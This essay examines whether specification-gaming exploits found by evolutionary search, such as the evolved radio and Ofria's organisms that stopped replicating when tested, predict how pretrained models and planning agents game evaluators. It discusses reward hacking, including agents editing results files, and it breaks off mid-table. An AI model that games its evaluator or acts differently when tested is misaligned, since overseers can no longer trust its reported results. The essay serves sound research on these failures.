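# Do the exploits found by blind evolutionary search predict what pretrained models and planning agents will do?

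## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

An evolutionary algorithm searches for solutions by a process loosely modelled on breeding. It copies a population of candidate solutions, changes the copies at random, scores each one, and keeps the high scorers as parents for the next round. Engineers have used such algorithms to design lenses, circuits and robot bodies, and to repair software. A person has to write the formula or simulation that produces the score, and sometimes the winning design scores very well but is useless. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 accounts of surprises from researchers in the field, many of this kind. In one, an algorithm produced an optical system that met its formal specification but had a lens more than 20 metres thick.

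These stories are also used in arguments about advanced AI. In a favourite example, researchers wanted a circuit that would generate a steady signal, but the search produced one that worked as a radio, picking up emissions from nearby computers. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* points out that Nick Bostrom alludes to this case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An Alignment Forum note titled *rich domain* mentions it alongside the advice to assume that a smarter-than-human intelligence could exploit the tiniest loophole in people's reasoning about safety. But the search that produced the radio had no information about what a radio or a laboratory is, whereas current AI systems start from a vast record of what people have written and built, and some of them plan. Whether the old cases are any guide to such systems depends on exactly what the cases establish, and stating that precisely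 requires defining some terms.

### A robot scored on distance

Suppose a team wants a robot that can walk. They write a simulator with gravity, friction and a flat floor, and a scoring program that measures how far the robot's centre of mass has moved after ten simulated seconds. Each candidate is a short Python program that lists a robot's blocks, joints and motors. The simulator and the scoring program together are the *evaluator*, meaning whatever assigns the score. In other settings the evaluator might be a reward signal, a set of software tests, or a second model acting as judge.

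The team wants a robot that walks, but the evaluator measures distance, and some designs cover distance without walking. A tall, stiff tower topples forward, moving its centre of mass several metres. A tiny robot twitches a leg so fast that the leg is below the floor at the end of a time step. The simulator corrects the error with a strong push, and repeated pushes move the robot along. A third program writes "1,000 metres" into the file where the scoring program stores its result, without building a working robot.

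All of these are *exploits*, meaning solutions that score highly under the evaluator without achieving what its designers intended. The definition follows *Specification gaming* by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), which describes behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". A strange solution is not necessarily an exploit. Krakovna and colleagues count Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled expert players, as a desirable novelty, and they concede that no objective test separates such novelties from gaming. If the search produced a robot that rolls like a wheel, the team would have to decide whether they had wanted it to walk on legs or only to move.

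The *intended domain* is the part of the world, or of the computer, that the designers expected a solution to use. For the robot, it is the body and the floor. The tower stays within that domain, but the file-writing program goes outside it.

Exploits also differ in what they depend on. The twitching leg is a *low-level exploit*, one that depends on details below the level at which people reason, such as rounding errors, time steps or stray signals. Writing to the results file is a *semantic exploit* because it depends on the file's role in scoring. The tower fits neither label well, since it needs only ordinary falling and a careless definition of success. The labels describe only the exploit, so a search can find a semantic exploit without representing the roles it depends on. Lehman and colleagues describe this happening in an evolutionary program-repair system, where one candidate deleted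 the files holding the correct answers and every candidate then got a perfect score.

### Ways of searching for the robot

The team begins with random mutation. The program slightly changes a number, deletes a block or duplicates a motor, and keeps the designs that travel far. This is *blind search*, which changes candidates without any model of what they mean or what the designers want, and keeps those that score well. It still has a *prior*, the probability it assigns to each candidate before any scoring. The prior comes from the starting design, the kinds of change the program can make, and the format of the candidates. For example, if the format allows at most ten blocks, a tower of fifty blocks has probability zero.

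Next the team replaces the random mutator with a model trained on human designs and changes nothing else. The model proposes the sort of change an engineer might make, such as lengthening both front legs together. It has a *human prior*, meaning a prior learned from human text, code, designs or behaviour. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) did something similar in *Evolution through Large Models*. They evolved Python programs describing two-dimensional robots made of masses and springs, scored the robots on distance, and generated the mutations with a language model trained on code changes from GitHub. The model had never seen such a robot in training. It therefore had a human prior over code edits rather than over ways of walking, which matters when someone asks what "the human prior" should have prevented.

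Human priors include *affordances*, the uses that an object or interface suggests to a person, as a ladder suggests climbing. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed how much these suggestions help people play. Forty people finished a simple platform game in just under a minute on average. Another forty took about two minutes to finish the same game with new textures that hid what the objects were. A curiosity-driven learning program that started without such knowledge needed about four million actions for either version. In the robot example, a leg suggests stepping. A file named "results" also suggests uses to anyone who has written software, and these may include cheating.

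How much the prior matters depends on *selection pressure*, meaning how strongly the scores shift the search away from its prior. The best of ten designs drawn from the trained model will look much like the model's usual proposals, but the best of ten million may be something the model almost never proposes. Researchers measure selection pressure by the number of samples or by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

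Finally, the team could hand the whole job to an AI agent that reads the simulator's code, forms a plan, tests a design and revises it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A system that plans in this way is an optimizer. A bottle cap is not, because it doesn't search for anything, even though a designer optimized it to hold water in. A *learned optimizer* is a trained model that searches or plans toward a goal when it acts. Under the paper's definition, whether a model qualifies depends on its internal structure, which is hard to establish from outside. People usually use the term more loosely for current agents, to include a model that visibly drafts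 and compares plans.

A learned optimizer has its own objective, which may differ from the one it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might head for either, because training rewarded reaching doors and reaching red things equally. An evolved robot body has a shape and a score, but no objective of its own.

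### Two expectations

One expectation is that human priors steer search toward the uses people intended. Lehman and colleagues argue in the 2018 collection that fitness functions, the scoring formulas of evolutionary algorithms, often leave out what experts know implicitly, because experts consider some solutions so absurd that nobody thinks to penalise them. In one project, an algorithm had to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions, and it produced high-scoring layouts that a specialist rejected as chaotic heaps of polyhedral rocks. On this view, a model trained on real geological maps would seldom propose such heaps, because its prior would supply the knowledge missing from the scoring formula.

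A remark in Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* supports the same view, though it is meant as a warning. People may fail to think of perverse strategies because they look for options that are normal and good. A system that had learned to search as people do might miss the same strategies. A further argument about chat assistants concerns their character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, when they learn to predict text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In a shorter account, *persona selection model*, Anthropic writes that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default". If so, one might predict what an agent will do with the robot by asking what a decent engineer would do. But people cheat too, which weakens the argument. Krakovna and colleagues'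 everyday example of gaming is a student who copies another's homework.

The opposing view is that more capable systems will find subtler exploits. Krakovna and colleagues argue that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer one stays closer to what the designer wanted. *Edge instantiation*, an essay on the extreme solutions that maximisation tends to favour, adds that an agent's solutions may look normal at first and turn extreme once it gains new options or searches more widely. On this view, good behaviour in weak systems is poor evidence that stronger ones will behave well.

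*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to models trained on human data. It collects 26 anecdotes from across machine learning and concludes that, contrary to hopes, these models' common sense has not curbed exploits. Instead, the models "supercharge" the old failures by moving them from low-level artefacts to targets such as labels, descriptions and judges. The robot example illustrates the mechanism. Human code is full of files, tests and scoring scripts, so a model trained on it also learns where a score comes from.

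Both expectations could be partly right, since a human prior could make the twitching leg rarer and the edited results file more common. They differ on the total amount of exploitation and on what happens under heavy selection on the score. The steering view holds only if the prior still influences behavior under that selection. For the capability view to hold, the added ability to find exploits must outweigh any added inclination to do the job properly.

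### Existing, being reached and being chosen

People debating this question often confuse three claims about an exploit. The first is that it *exists*, meaning that the evaluator would give a high score to some candidate that defeats the evaluator's purpose. The second is that a given search can *reach* it, meaning that the search has a reasonable chance of producing that candidate within its budget. The third is that a system that could use the exploit would *choose* to do so.

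An exploit found by evolutionary search proves that the evaluator it was found in can be exploited. Once the twitching robot has scored well, we know that the simulator rewards twitching, and that flaw remains if a more capable search method is used. The case is only an analogy for other evaluators. The collected cases also can't be used to estimate how often exploits occur, because Lehman and colleagues put out a call for anecdotes and selected from 90 submissions. That is a good way to find surprises, but it doesn't count the runs in which nothing odd happened. Still, the cases are a reason not to assume that any new evaluator is free of exploits.

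Whether an exploit is within reach depends on the search as well as the exploit, so evidence about reach carries over only between searches with similar formats, mutations, starting points and budgets. In a small test, Lehman, Jain and colleagues showed how much searches can differ. They planted up to five bugs in a short program and checked whether a single mutation could fix them all. With five bugs, random mutation never succeeded in 100,000 trials, while a model trained on human code changes did. The target was a correct program, but the same reasoning applies to exploits. In both cases, success depends on whether the search tends to make the necessary changes together.

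An exploit can also go undiscovered for years. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the dungeon game NetHack that had to find a character called the Oracle. The agent learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations, which give other monsters random appearances, and the reward function counted a monster that looked like the Oracle as the Oracle. This exploit had always been possible, but earlier algorithms tested on the task had not found it.

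Evolutionary cases are nearly uninformative about whether an agent will choose to use an exploit it has found, because blind search leaves no gap between reaching an exploit and using it. The program generates the twitching robot, measures it and keeps it, and at no point could the robot decline. A planning agent can find the writable results file in the code and then edit it, leave it alone, or report it to the team. What it does depends on the goal it pursues and how it represents the request, and a record of mutated robots contains no information about either. Training can narrow the gap again. If developers reward an agent thousands of times for whatever scores well, training selects among its habits much as evolution selects among bodies, and a habit of editing results files will spread if it raises the score.

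### Evidence that would tell the expectations apart

The most useful comparison holds the objective fixed and changes only the prior. For the robot, random mutation and the trained model would each generate candidates in the same format, using the same simulator, scoring program and number of trials. Someone would then inspect the high-scoring candidates and count low-level and semantic exploits separately. Fewer exploits from the trained model would support the steering view, especially if the difference held as the number of samples grew. The capability view would gain support if the model found exploits that blind search never produced in the same number of trials, and more support if stronger models found more of them.

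Giving each search the same number of trials does not make the comparison fair, because a search that achieves little will also exploit the evaluator little. A fair comparison looks at how designs with similar scores earned them, which published experiments often don't do. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) reports an experiment that varied only the model. Three sizes of one code-writing model evolved the same kind of robot under the same objective, and the largest, with six billion parameters, produced fitter and more varied robots. But fitness is the score the evaluator assigns, so higher fitness could reflect better walking or better exploitation, and we would have to look at the robots to know which.

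Fixed guardrails can also make the result harder to interpret. In the robot experiments of Lehman, Jain and colleagues, the programming interface limited the strength of the springs and the spacing of the joints to keep designs from breaking the physics engine. This ruled out some exploits whether or not the human prior would have steered the search away from them. Even with these limits, one of the starting designs led to high-scoring robots that "tend to exploit chaotic dynamics" and seemed to suit only flat ground. From other starting designs, the same model more often produced robots that moved predictably, so a comparison of priors also needs to hold the starting design fixed.

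The main experiment by Dubey and colleagues is a good template for studying exploits, except that it measured speed. They kept the game's structure, reward and shortest route to the goal identical across versions, changed what players could recognise, and gave each version to 120 new players. Average completion time rose from 1.8 minutes to about 20 when the graphics hid every cue about objects. A matching study of exploits would put a loophole in each version and count the players who used it.

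Testing whether a system chooses to use an exploit requires a different test. The experimenter first has to show that the system can carry out the exploit, for instance by asking for it outright, and then measure how often the system uses it when asked only to do the task. Without the first step, a low rate might reflect either restraint or inability. The agent's training also matters, since most current agents have had reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on top of their training on human data. If such an agent edits the results file, it may have learned where the file was from the human data and acquired the habit of editing it from the later rewards. To separate these influences, the experimenter has to compare the agent with the same model before the reward training.

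## How did blind evolutionary search find its exploits?

An evolutionary algorithm has no human data or plans to draw on, so it can find an exploit only through the way it encodes candidates, the changes it makes to them and the scores it gets back. The clearest record of how these work together is *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), although the circuit it describes is not an exploit. Thompson evolved the circuit to tell a low tone from a high one, testing every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulator.

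### One generation on Thompson's chip

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can change by writing bits to the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. Eighteen bits set what each cell did with the signals from its four neighbours, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. That string is the *encoding*, or genotype, and the physical circuit it produces is the phenotype. No string could damage the chip, so Thompson didn't have to restrict the search to circuits an engineer would find sensible.

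The run began with 50 random strings. To *score* one, the computer reset the chip, loaded the string and fed the circuit ten half-second bursts of tone, five at 1 kHz and five at 10 kHz, in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

where k₁ and k₂ are calibration constants. A circuit scores well if its average output voltage differs sharply between the two tones, and it doesn't matter which tone gives the higher voltage.

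*Selection* came next. The algorithm copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and filled the other 49 places with offspring. It chose parents by rank, so that the top string had, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle one. It applied *crossover* with probability 0.7, cutting two parent strings at the same random point and joining the front of one to the back of the other. It then applied *mutation*, flipping an average of 2.7 bits per string. The new generation went back to the chip for scoring, and the cycle repeated.

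Each evaluation took five seconds, so a generation took about four minutes and 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. That is about 250,000 evaluations, while 1,800 bits allow about 10⁵⁴² different strings. A search that samples so little of the space depends on good candidates having slightly better ones nearby. Thompson's earlier attempts failed because they lacked this. He scored circuits only on whether their output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical one from a zero, so a circuit whose output had moved part of the way toward that voltage scored no higher.

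### A circuit that used more than its wiring

Thompson gave the circuit no clock and no external timing parts. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one tone repeats every millisecond and the other every tenth of a millisecond. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The best random circuit put out a constant 5 volts for every input and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 650, the output stayed mostly high for the low tone but still copied the high one. The circuits then produced waveforms that no digital designer would have accepted. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and from then on the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

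Thompson first traced the wires to find out which cells mattered. Only about half of the cells and connections had any route to the output. He then looked for the largest set of cells that he could clamp (fix at a constant value) without changing the circuit's behaviour. This left 32 of the 100 cells unclamped. A few of those had no connected path to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. One such cell's output went nowhere, but two active signals passed through the cell, and clamping it severely degraded the circuit's behaviour. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

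The circuit was also sensitive to temperature, but Thompson measured perfect operation over the range of about 10 °C that the population had experienced during the run. When he heated the chip to 43.0 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong value a small fraction of the time. Lehman and colleagues therefore overstate the sensitivity when they write that the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. Another member of the final population was almost perfect in the new place, and 100 more generations restored full performance. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports the same basic result on newer hardware, with a tone discriminator evolved on a current chip from a different manufacturer.

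The finished circuit is still not an exploit. The chip's makers meant its cells to act as digital gates, but Thompson had set out to let the search use the silicon's physics freely, and he got the tone discriminator he wanted. Lehman and colleagues accordingly list it among the valid surprises, along with a six-legged robot that walked on its elbows.

The real exploit in Thompson's experiment was a circuit that simply connected the input to the output. When he set both calibration constants to 1, such circuits earned a small score because the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. Nothing else scored better in the early generations, so the population got stuck there. Thompson then measured the effect and chose constants that gave a plain wire a score of zero. These constants differ by less than 1%, so a very small error had been enough to trap the search.

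### An oscillator that was a radio

The evolved radio came from a similar experiment, except that the loophole was still open during the run. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. Conventional oscillators get their timing from a capacitor, and large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he wanted an oscillator without capacitors. He used a board on which computer-controlled switches could connect ten transistors in many ways.

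Random transistor networks almost never oscillate, because oscillation needs precise operating conditions. In preliminary runs Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, and the search had nothing to build on. He therefore added a reward for the size of the output signal, even if the signal was just noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz the score became

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − | f_target − f |)

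and at lower frequencies it was *a* alone. Here *a* is the average amplitude, *f* the average frequency, f_target the desired 25 kHz and *k* a constant. Up to the target, the last bracket is simply equal to *f*, so a 5 kHz signal earns a fifth of what a 25 kHz signal earns. The ratio f_min / f_max compares the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings and equals 1 when all of them agree. The readings were 100 microseconds apart, so the whole measurement covered 2 milliseconds, enough time for a true 25 kHz wave to repeat 50 times.

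The formula makes it fairly easy to reconstruct how a radio could evolve in steps, without the search having to find a complete one by luck. A circuit that slightly amplifies electrical noise scores better than a silent one because *a* is larger, and more amplification scores better still. Once the signal passes about 10 millivolts, the measuring device begins to register a frequency, and the second term starts to affect the score. After that, any mutation that makes the circuit amplify something faster or steadier improves the score. The laboratory's PCs were giving off radio signals that held steady for 2 milliseconds, and the formula did not take a signal's source into account.

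The copper tracks of the circuit board served as the aerial the circuits needed. The tracks led to an open switch whose very high electrical resistance let the circuit respond to extremely weak signals. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close. Layzell discovered the failure only when he looked at the output on an oscilloscope and saw that the supposedly steady wave was weak and its frequency changed rapidly.

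Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency, but these circuits were just as peculiar physically. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%. Some of the circuits stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In an earlier experiment, circuits relied on the oscilloscope measuring them for a path to ground, and they failed when Layzell disconnected it.

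Two decades later, a short measurement caused a similar problem. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved a pulse oscillator by counting how often the output voltage rose past a threshold in one second. The score depended only on the number of pulses, so uneven spacing did not lower it. The best circuit reached the maximum score, but its voltage dipped at irregular intervals, and later counts missed the target by as much as 100 pulses per second. Whitley and colleagues suggest that a one-second test may have been too short to enforce a regular rhythm.

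### Free energy in a simulated pool

In simulations, the loopholes are in the program that stands in for physics. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) evolved animated creatures made of blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator at first calculated motion with the Euler method, which moves time forward in small steps and assumes that speeds and forces stay constant within each step. The resulting error is tiny for slow motion, but for fast motion it can add energy that no real body would have.

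A weight bouncing on a spring is a textbook example of how steeply the error grows. Its true energy is constant, but the simplest Euler method multiplies it by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every time step, where ω is the rate of oscillation and Δt is the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by 0.01% per step. If it is 0.5, the energy grows by 25%. Sims's creatures were more complicated, but the consequence was similar. Some of them twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. A creature that twitched a little faster would have gained a little more energy, so evolution could also reach this exploit through small improvements.

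Sims found another bug when he evolved jumping. Creatures that knocked two of their own corners together in a certain way triggered an error in the collision code that threw them into the air. He fixed both bugs, and the later creatures moved legitimately.

A soft-robot simulator built by Nick Cheney and colleagues saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Body size, which the programmers had thought of as a feature of the robot, therefore also controlled the precision of the physics. Robots evolved with only a handful of cells, and the long steps let them travel on the simulator's corrective pushes, like the twitching robot in the walking example.

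### Very distant moves

Evolution found some exploits even though partial versions of them earned no reward. In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose designers gave its output units an exponential function so that it could choose squares over a wide range of distances. Lehman and colleagues report that evolution settled on networks that opened with an extremely distant move. Most opponents were ordinary search programs that enlarged their stored board to include every new move, so they ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

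The evolved network produced a large number, which its exponential output made easy, and producing large numbers was associated with winning. A person who planned this would have needed to know how opponents stored the board, what happens when memory runs out and how the tournament treated a crash, none of which the network represented.

Robert Feldt came across a similarly quick exploit in 1997 while evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the task to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number overflowed the space reserved for it and the simulator read it as zero. Zero force meant no strain on the aircraft or pilot, and therefore a perfect score.

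### Programs that stopped copying themselves during a test

Charles Ofria's experiment, which Lehman and colleagues also recount, had no scoring formula. His digital organisms were small programs that copied themselves and competed for computer time. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. To study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, Ofria had to keep faster replication from spreading. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent.

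Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, and they replicated quickly everywhere else.

Ordinary selection is enough to explain this behavior, even though it looks like deliberate deception. The test deleted only mutants that replicated faster than their parents, so a mutant that didn't replicate at all during the test was safe. Suppose a mutation made an organism halt on the test inputs and changed nothing else. The organism would pass the test and still replicate as fast as before in its normal environment. Its descendants would also halt when tested, so they would pass even if later mutations made them replicate faster in that environment. The order of events in Ofria's run may have been different, but no step requires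 an organism to represent a test, an experimenter or a reason to hide.

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates still rose slowly because organisms now performed the tasks that made them faster only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow when tested, and could replicate faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by replacing the separate test with a system that tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

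### Q*bert

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved neural networks to play Atari games from screen pixels. They used an evolution strategy, which, unlike Thompson's algorithm, keeps a single parent. The parent was a network with about 1.7 million weights. In each round the algorithm made 798 copies of the parent, added random noise to all the weights of each copy and had each one play a game. It then averaged the noise of the 50 best copies, giving more influence to those with higher scores, and added that average to the parent to produce the next parent.

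In Q*bert, a player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour while enemies chase it. One evolved player stopped trying to finish the level. Instead, it waited for an enemy to come close and jumped off the edge, the enemy followed and died, and the player repeated this indefinitely. The published accounts disagree about why this worked. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the player lost a life but earned enough points from the kill to get another. Lehman and colleagues, whose many co-authors include Chrabaszcz, say that a known bug kept the game from counting the lost life. So the player was farming points within the rules according to the earlier account, but exploiting a programming error according to the later one.

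The other discovery was plainly a bug. A player finished the first level and then hopped about in what looked like a random way. The game didn't move on to the next level, but the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million. The previous record was around 24,000. Lehman and colleagues report that the original developers of Q*bert, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

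Even so, the trick was unreliable. Each evaluation began with a random number of idle moves, up to 30, and the same trained network scored low in 22 of 30 evaluations. Only one of the three long training runs found the trick. The other two ended with average scores of about 16,700 and 5,100.

### What made these exploits reachable

In nearly all these cases the search worked at a more detailed level than a designer would. Thompson's algorithm flipped configuration bits, Layzell's algorithm set switches, and the Atari players changed through noise added to their weights. Gordon and Bentley point out in *On Evolvable Hardware* that some designers treat components as perfect digital gates, although they are physically analogue amplifiers. This simplification keeps the number of possible designs manageable, but it also keeps engineers away from circuits that depend on stray capacitance or on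 the radio emissions of a PC. A search that edits the raw configuration and scores only the output can find such circuits.

The encoding still determines which exploits are available. A simulation of Layzell's board would have contained no radio waves unless he had programmed them in, as Bird and Layzell argue, so no search inside it could have evolved a radio. The simulation would have had other weaknesses, like those Sims and Feldt encountered.

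The search found exploits in two ways. It reached the radio and the fast-twitching swimmers through a series of small changes, each of which raised the score. The aircraft controller and the tic-tac-toe player seem to have needed only one large number, which their encodings made easy to produce. Blind search is unlikely to find an exploit that requires several precise changes, none of them useful without the others. The same limit applies to intended solutions. In Layzell's preliminary runs and under Thompson's failed scoring rule, the search found nothing because partial progress earned nothing. Adding partial rewards to help a search can therefore also lead it to an exploit, as happened when Layzell rewarded noise.

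When an honest solution and an exploit both scored well, which one blind search found depended on which was easier to reach. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive toward a light, an experiment that Lehman and colleagues include among the valid surprises in their collection. The standard design steers with delicate left and right corrections, but many of the evolved robots reached the light by spinning. Spinning was easier to reach because it occupied an enormous region of the possible settings, compared with a tiny one for the standard design.

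Exploits are often easier to reach than honest success. In an experiment on learning by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, simulated animals had to find out which foods were poisonous. The experimenters always alternated food and poison, and the search produced networks with almost no connections, which ignored the food and reversed their last choice. This took a much simpler network than learning did. A bug that is easier to reach than honest success has a good chance of being found, which explains why Sims could write that bugs in a simulation "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". "Inevitably" is too strong, though, because two of the three long Q*bert runs missed the big bug.

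Most of the results were fragile outside the conditions that produced them. Layzell's radios needed computers nearby, and Ofria's first set of organisms depended on inputs that never changed. Fragility is a poor test for cheating, though, because solutions that didn't cheat often broke too. Whitley and colleagues loaded their evolved oscillator onto three more chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third ran at a very different frequency. They also tested a hand-designed oscillator on four chips, and it worked on all of them, with frequencies within about 6% of one another. The fragile solutions had all been tested under narrow conditions, and nothing in the search favored designs that would work elsewhere.

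The obvious remedy is to vary the conditions, and Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. This should eliminate circuits that depend on one chip's quirks, but it wouldn't correct an error in the scoring rule, which is the same on every chip. Repairing faults one at a time can also be slow. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists fixed their energy model, but the next run broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

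### Anecdotes without a denominator

These stories can't be used to estimate how often exploits occur, because they are, in the words of Lehman and colleagues, a "greatest hits" collection, with no count of uneventful runs. The collection is also an incomplete record of exploits. Lehman and colleagues say that most such results were never published, because researchers saw them as a nuisance, fixed the bug and ran the experiment again. Many ordinary exploits are probably missing, as are exploits that nobody noticed. A lens 20 metres thick is easy to notice, and so is a score of a million in Q*bert. But the radio passed every automatic check and was discovered only because Layzell looked at the signal. An exploit that looked more like success could have been published as one. The collection therefore probably contains too many absurd exploits and too few plausible ones, which makes it hard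 to compare with the behaviour of systems that imitate people.

Dharna and colleagues drew most of their later cases from previously undocumented accounts and mostly left out tests staged to see whether a model would misbehave. Their selection rules differ from those of Lehman and colleagues, so comparing the two collections can't show whether exploits have become more or less common as AI systems have changed.

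An anecdote can still establish how something happened. Layzell's scoring formula, the 2-millisecond window and the effect of a nearby hand are good evidence that the circuit worked as a radio, and that evidence would be just as strong if a thousand other experiments had gone smoothly. The stories also refute some general claims, such as the claim that an evaluator must be sound if competent people built it and used it for years. The physicists' carbon model is a counterexample, because it was well tested and still failed at the first attempt.

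The frequency of exploits can only be estimated from experiments with a known number of runs, and those numbers are small. At least half of Layzell's 20 runs ended in a real oscillator, so at most ten ended in a radio. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested eight games and reported bugs in only one. They also ran a second evolution strategy, developed at OpenAI, for the same time on the same games. On Q*bert, none of its three runs scored near a million, compared with one of three for the simpler method. With so few runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

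## Does the kind of search matter, or only what it starts from?

Nearly all the exploits described so far came from evolutionary algorithms, and a sceptic could say that evolution is the wrong comparison for trained models. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a forceful case of this kind about a different outcome, the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities leap ahead in many domains at once. People who expect it often point to human history, in which evolution slowly produced brains that then gained abilities far faster than evolution had added them. They suspect that training could likewise produce a system that improves much faster than training improves it.

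Pope replies that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. An animal learns all its life, but its learning dies with it because only genes pass to the next generation. Humans began passing on some of what they learned through culture. At two learning updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one per generation. Even if people passed on only a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture would advance roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers spend most of their computing power on training one large model directly, rather than running a slow outer search over fast learners and deleting each learner after a single step. AI training therefore has no comparable loss of learning that a change like culture could fix.

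Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objects that civilisation's sudden leap must count somewhat in favour of a sudden leap in AI, because people would have counted millions of years of slow, steady progress against one. Mowshowitz also thinks AI systems that help with AI research would be doing much the same thing as humans did when they began to teach one another.

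In a comment on Mowshowitz's reply, Pope restated the argument in terms of probability. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Pope thinks the human leap was almost certain whether or not optimization in general tends to produce leaps, so it should not change anyone's mind about that tendency. This follows if culture explains the whole leap. But anyone who is not sure that it does should still update a little, so calling the leap "little evidence" is easier to defend than calling it "no evidence".

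None of this settles anything about exploits, because Pope's main disanalogy concerns fast learners inside a slow search, and most of the old cases had no such learners. Thompson's algorithm directly scored circuits, and Sims's directly scored creatures, much as a training run scores a model's answers. But we can still use Pope's method, which is to find the mechanism behind the old outcome and check whether the new case has it too. For exploits, the mechanism is a flawed evaluator and a search that reaches the flaw and keeps whatever scores well. Reinforcement learning can supply both, even if the model never develops a goal of its own. In the same comment, Pope discusses the hypothesis that agents trained by reinforcement learning simply do what they are trained to do. He considers it false, but closer to the truth than most of his readers think. An agent that fit this hypothesis would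 use any exploit that its training had rewarded.

### Two differences that usually come together

The old evolutionary searches mutated their candidates at random and mostly started from random designs. Language models learn through gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the score, and they have already learned from a vast amount of human text before they are trained on rewards. Either difference could affect which exploits a search finds, so it helps to consider them separately.

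The line between mutation and gradients is less sharp than it sounds. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, train language models with an evolution strategy, the kind of algorithm that found the Q*bert bug. With N noisy copies of the model, it updates the weights w by

w ← w + α × (1/N) × Σ Rᵢ εᵢ

where εᵢ is the noise added to copy *i*, Rᵢ is that copy's score and α sets the step size. Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, uses a reinforcement-learning method called population-based REINFORCE. It draws weights wᵢ from a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ, and follows the gradient of the expected score:

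μ ← μ + α × (1/N) × Σ Rᵢ (wᵢ − μ) / σ²

Each draw equals μ + σεᵢ, so the last factor is εᵢ/σ. When the spread σ is fixed, the two rules differ only by a constant. Ha notes the connection.

In practice, the methods differ more in where the randomness enters. An evolution strategy randomly changes the weights and then tests how each changed model performs. The usual reinforcement learning for language models keeps the weights fixed while the model writes, choosing each word partly by chance, and then uses a gradient to make the better-scoring choices more likely.

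The table below gives an exploit for each combination of search type and starting point. The example for mutation from a pretrained start comes from *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a study of evolutionary searches in which a language model writes the mutations.

| How candidates change | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
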